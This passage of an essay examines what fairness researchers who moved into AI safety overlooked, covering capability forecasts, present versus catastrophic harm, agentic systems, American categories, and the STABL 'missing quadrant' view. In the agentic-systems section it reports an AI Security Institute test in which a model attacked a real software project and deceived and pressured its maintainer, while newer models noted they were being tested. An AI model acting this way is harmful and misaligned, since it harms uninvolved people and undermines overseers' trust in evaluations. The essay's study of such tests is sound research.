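The hardest objection to answer is that the people who would be harmed cannot supply evidence of a harm that has not happened yet. One technical interviewee described safety researchers as "trying to be proactive and front-run against hypothetical harms". Nobody can ethically wait for a model to help with a real biological attack to measure the damage, or release a deceptive model to see whom it deceives. Such risks call for closed tests before the public is exposed.

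AI safety researchers do use human subjects, for example in uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task by randomly assigning them to attempt it with or without AI. Two of Bo's interviewees described this as the kind of human research that many in the field prefer. The studies produce a number, but they may not explain why some participants succeeded and others gave up. Bo and colleagues would add interviews and observation to learn why. They also point out that researchers in human-computer interaction have long worked on making laboratory tasks realistic, which people running uplift studies acknowledge is a problem for them too.

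## What the newcomers tended to overlook

Critics say that the fairness researchers who entered AI safety underestimated what AI would be able to do, concentrated on harm that had already happened, pictured AI as a classifier that makes one decision, and relied on American categories. Most of the evidence concerns the FAccT community as a whole. That community's best-known sceptics about AI's abilities never joined a safety team, so their record is only a rough guide to the people who did.

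### Forecasts about what models could do

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google, contains the most influential sceptical argument. Bender and colleagues defined language models as systems that learn to predict text. Because language pairs forms, such as words, with meanings, and the training data contain only the forms, they concluded that a model has no access to meaning. They called it a "stochastic parrot" because it only strings words together according to probability. When models did well on tests of understanding, they attributed the results to accidental clues in the questions, and asked whether researchers who chased such scores had been "led down the garden path".

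Test scores can't settle whether a model understands, because people mean different things by "understand". But sceptics made other claims that anyone can check. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Alexander Koller argued that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, could already add two-digit numbers that year.

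The 2021 paper underestimated misuse in a similar way. Bender and colleagues imagined people asking a model for "dangerous knowledge", such as advice on avoiding tax. They assumed that users would know the answer was not credible and would treat it only as a clue for further searches. OpenAI has since found hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra that are far more dangerous than advice of that kind.

They also thought that even large companies probably could not afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with changing language. Anthropic published system cards for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and for Fable 5.1 in September. A new version does not have to be completely retrained, so this does not strictly refute their claim, but cost has not prevented updates in the way they feared.

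Bender (2024) went further in *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, saying that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*. Taken literally, this is wrong. Guessing on a test with four options per question gets about 25%, and it does not produce long proofs in which every step is valid. In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* reports that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

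Bender may have meant that no part of a model's training is designed to make its answers true, so a correct answer is just plausible wording that happens to be right. That applies to a model that has only learned to predict text, but developers now also reward models for solving mathematics problems and writing programs that work.

Bender and colleagues wrote that automatic captions "likely may never be good enough" to replace human ones. They added that Deaf communities sometimes prefer human captions together with sign-language interpretation, which makes the forecast harder to score because accuracy alone cannot settle it.

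The paper's warnings have held up much better than its estimates of capability. Bender and colleagues wrote that running models could use far more energy than training them. In November 2026, the International Energy Agency projected that data centres' electricity use would double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities causing about three-quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Bender and colleagues also warned that companies were collecting more data than they could document, and Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 still covers its training data in a few paragraphs. They cited an experiment in which researchers extracted personal information from a language model and found that larger models leaked more. They also expected people to read intentions into fluent text that had none behind it,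 and governments now pay for research on how chatbots persuade people.

All of these warnings could hold even if models were capable. A more useful model attracts more users, which increases electricity use and gives people more reason to trust its output. A researcher could therefore be badly wrong about what models would be able to do and still be right about much of the damage.

Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, blames the parrot metaphor for a wider failure among left-wing writers, who treat basic questions about AI's abilities as settled. Apart from Bender, the article mostly quotes journalists, podcasters and social media users, so it is good evidence that the metaphor spread but weak evidence of what fairness researchers believe. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider "AI capability deniers" an oversimplified label for people in AI ethics. Bender and Mitchell, who co-wrote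 the parrot paper, both published updates on the subject in 2026, according to Salvaggio (2026), an essay on what the original passage meant, which calls the parrot "an increasingly contested analogy".

The leading critics have not adopted the safety researchers' view. In November, Gebru argued on a podcast that AI data centres are not really necessary, according to the host's summary in Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, reject responsible use as an "untenable middle ground". They accept that people turn to AI with real needs, but deny that this makes it effective or worth its drawbacks. The drawbacks would still matter however capable AI became, but its effectiveness depends on what current models can do, so critics have to keep checking whether it works.

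Bender's objection that "AI" is not a coherent category was stronger when each task needed its own program. A single model can now translate, write software and prove theorems, although it still makes little sense to group that model with facial recognition.

Other researchers underestimated AI too, not just those in fairness. Bengio, for example, changed his forecast after ChatGPT. People who moved into testing frontier models had to measure the models' abilities themselves, so they probably corrected the mistake sooner than colleagues who stayed in their original fields, though nobody has compared the two groups' forecasts.

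### Harm that has already happened

Fairness researchers mostly studied products in use. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers had long dealt with injustice and tangible harm, while safety papers were mainly about anticipating risks from AI's growing capabilities. Laufer and colleagues classed 17% of FAccT papers from 2018 to 2021 as dealing with long-term impact, but the most common subject in that category was trust and disinformation.

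This habit is most dangerous when a harm is severe and hard to reverse. If hiring software rejects too many people from one group, an auditor can find the pattern, and the employer can correct the software and reconsider the applicants. If a model helps somebody release a pathogen, an audit afterwards cannot undo the harm.

But fairness researchers also tried to anticipate harms. Bender and colleagues recommended holding pre-mortems early, before researchers became too committed to an idea to change course. In a pre-mortem, an exercise from business, a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to possible causes. They also cited an experiment in which GPT-3 wrote as a conspiracy theorist, and worried that extremists would fill recruitment forums with such text. They called on developers to work out the effects of systems that imitate people before building them.

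Silva and Oduro dispute the assumption that present harm is less serious. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats the white bourgeois man as if he stood for all humanity. In their view, people in AI safety do the same when they decide whose suffering counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias. They quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, saying that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true, but it doesn't establish how likely extinction is or justify tolerating preventable harm in the meantime. Silva and Oduro's argument, in turn, is no reason to think loss of control unlikely.

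Some researchers closed this gap by changing research topics, as those from sociotechnical backgrounds did when they worked on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Safety researchers have the opposite gap, since few of their papers mention harm to people. They also share part of the newcomers' gap, because the main conferences have few papers on catastrophic risk.

### Systems that act over many steps

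The standard datasets of fairness research encouraged a narrow picture of what AI does. Of 75 FAccT papers that used an existing dataset, 14 used Adult Income, 13 used COMPAS and 8 used German Credit, going by Laufer and colleagues' percentages. In each, a row describes one person, and the model predicts one thing about them, such as whether they earn more than $50,000 a year, will reoffend or are a good credit risk. The researcher then compares error rates between groups. The model never has to choose what to do next or try another approach after failing.

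Some fairness researchers did study change over time, as Isaac had with predictive policing. Laufer and colleagues also found a cluster of papers on strategic responses, the ways people adapt to a classifier. For example, a loan applicant might close a credit card to get a better score. In that research the people adapt to the system, but an AI agent can also change its own behaviour to get round an obstacle.

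The UK AI Security Institute saw what this can lead to in a hacking test in July 2026. The institute had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access and turned off its safeguards against cyber misuse. The model attacked a real software project and used deception to pressure the project's maintainer. No harm resulted, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test, it attacked no less often. Yet when they asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

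A test of single questions would have recorded the right answer but not the conduct. Customers normally use the model with safeguards on, so the result does not show how often they would see anything similar. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also wrote more often that they were in a test, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

Agents also need different measures of success. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper, co-written by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, that recommends measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of attempts. Agent A always completes 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20, while agent B has an 80% chance of completing any task on any attempt. If an office runs every task five times, the number of tasks that succeed every time is

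A: 80

B: 100 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 33

Staff can learn which tasks to keep away from A. With B they would have to check everything.

The clearest counterexample to this criticism appeared at FAccT itself. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, urged the fairness community to anticipate harm from systems that are not fully under human control. They treated agency as a matter of degree and named four features that tend to increase it:

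- **Underspecification:** the user sets a goal without specifying how to reach it.
- **Directness of impact:** the system acts without a person stepping in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** the system behaves as if it were pursuing an objective.
- **Long-term planning:** its decisions depend on one another over a long period.

The model in the hacking test had all four to some degree. Chan and colleagues also insisted that calling a system agentic does not shift responsibility away from people. Their group included Tegan Maharaj, Shalaleh Rismani and David Krueger, so some researchers involved in both fields were thinking about agents well before agents became common products.

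One paper does not show that the whole community had noticed the problem. But evaluators elsewhere were slow too, and few of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. Newcomers have since helped to close this gap, including McGregor through his work on testing agents.

### American categories

Fairness researchers have criticised their own reliance on American categories. Laufer and colleagues coded papers, used computers to analyse vocabulary and citations, and ran a survey. They emailed 918 people who had written or reviewed papers for FAccT or helped organise the conference, and 60 (6.5%) replied. They sorted the answers to open questions by theme.

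Some respondents complained that Western and American values dominated the conference. One wrote that discussions assumed familiarity with ideas that are much more prominent in the United States than elsewhere. Others said that researchers tended to improve a questionable technology without asking whether anyone should use it, or that narrow measures of fairness helped companies excuse existing practices. Of the 54 people who described their politics, 67% chose "liberal" and none chose conservative or libertarian. Laufer and colleagues disclosed that all five of them were also on the left and worked at American universities. The survey drew few replies, all from people who chose to answer, so it cannot show how widely the community shared any of these criticisms.

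This reliance affects what an audit can find. Bender and colleagues pointed out that tests of language models generally start from the categories that US law protects, such as race and gender as Americans understand them. Someone in India who copied such a test could measure racial bias precisely without testing for caste bias. The measuring tools can also fail. One widely used toxicity detector rated sentences as more toxic when they merely mentioned a marginalised group.

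Moving into safety has not closed this gap. The participants in both Anthropic's public constitution and DeepMind's focus groups lived in the United States. In 2026, the International AI Safety Report dropped its section on the global research divide. Safety researchers appear to have the same weakness, since nearly everyone in Bo and colleagues' survey worked in North America or Europe. Relying on American institutions also exposes research to American politics. For example, the Trump administration planned to remove diversity from NIST's risk framework.

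### Expecting rapid progress without the usual safety outlook

Some researchers from the fairness community now expect rapid progress in AI but disagree with many safety researchers about what follows. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan took this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), when they launched STABL, a non-profit research organisation. Narayanan had written a textbook on fairness with Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt, who held the first FAT/ML workshop. Bommasani worked on both editions of the International AI Safety Report.

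Kapoor and colleagues chart how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, habits and the time organisations need to change. Many heads of AI companies score high on the first and low on the second, since they expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues say that some of the industry's strongest critics share this view and therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. People in the opposite corner treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit them. STABL aims to take both AI and the bottlenecks seriously.

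Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. A sceptic might doubt that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, because clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds new drugs. They agree with the sceptic that trials are the bottleneck, but ask how to make them faster without making them less safe, perhaps by doing some of the testing in computer simulations.

Narayanan and Kapoor had made part of this argument earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which also transformed society, and objected to treating it as a separate species that might become superintelligent.

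In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which many forecasts of explosive progress assume. They agree that AI has advanced quickly on tasks where success is easy to check, but see a "growing chasm" between progress on those tasks and progress on open-ended work. In their first experiments, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers AI agents had produced. The researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve, since the result may not last.

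Bottlenecks are most likely to slow AI where someone, such as a hospital or a regulator, has to approve its use. Criminals who use AI to break into computers need nobody's permission, so the damage could spread much faster than the benefits. Kapoor and colleagues' answer is resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. They call it the most neglected defence and regard alignment as only one defence among several. Häggström would reply that resilience is of little use against a machine that can defeat every human response. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that any system will be that powerful, but they no longer base that doubt on a low opinion of what AI can do.
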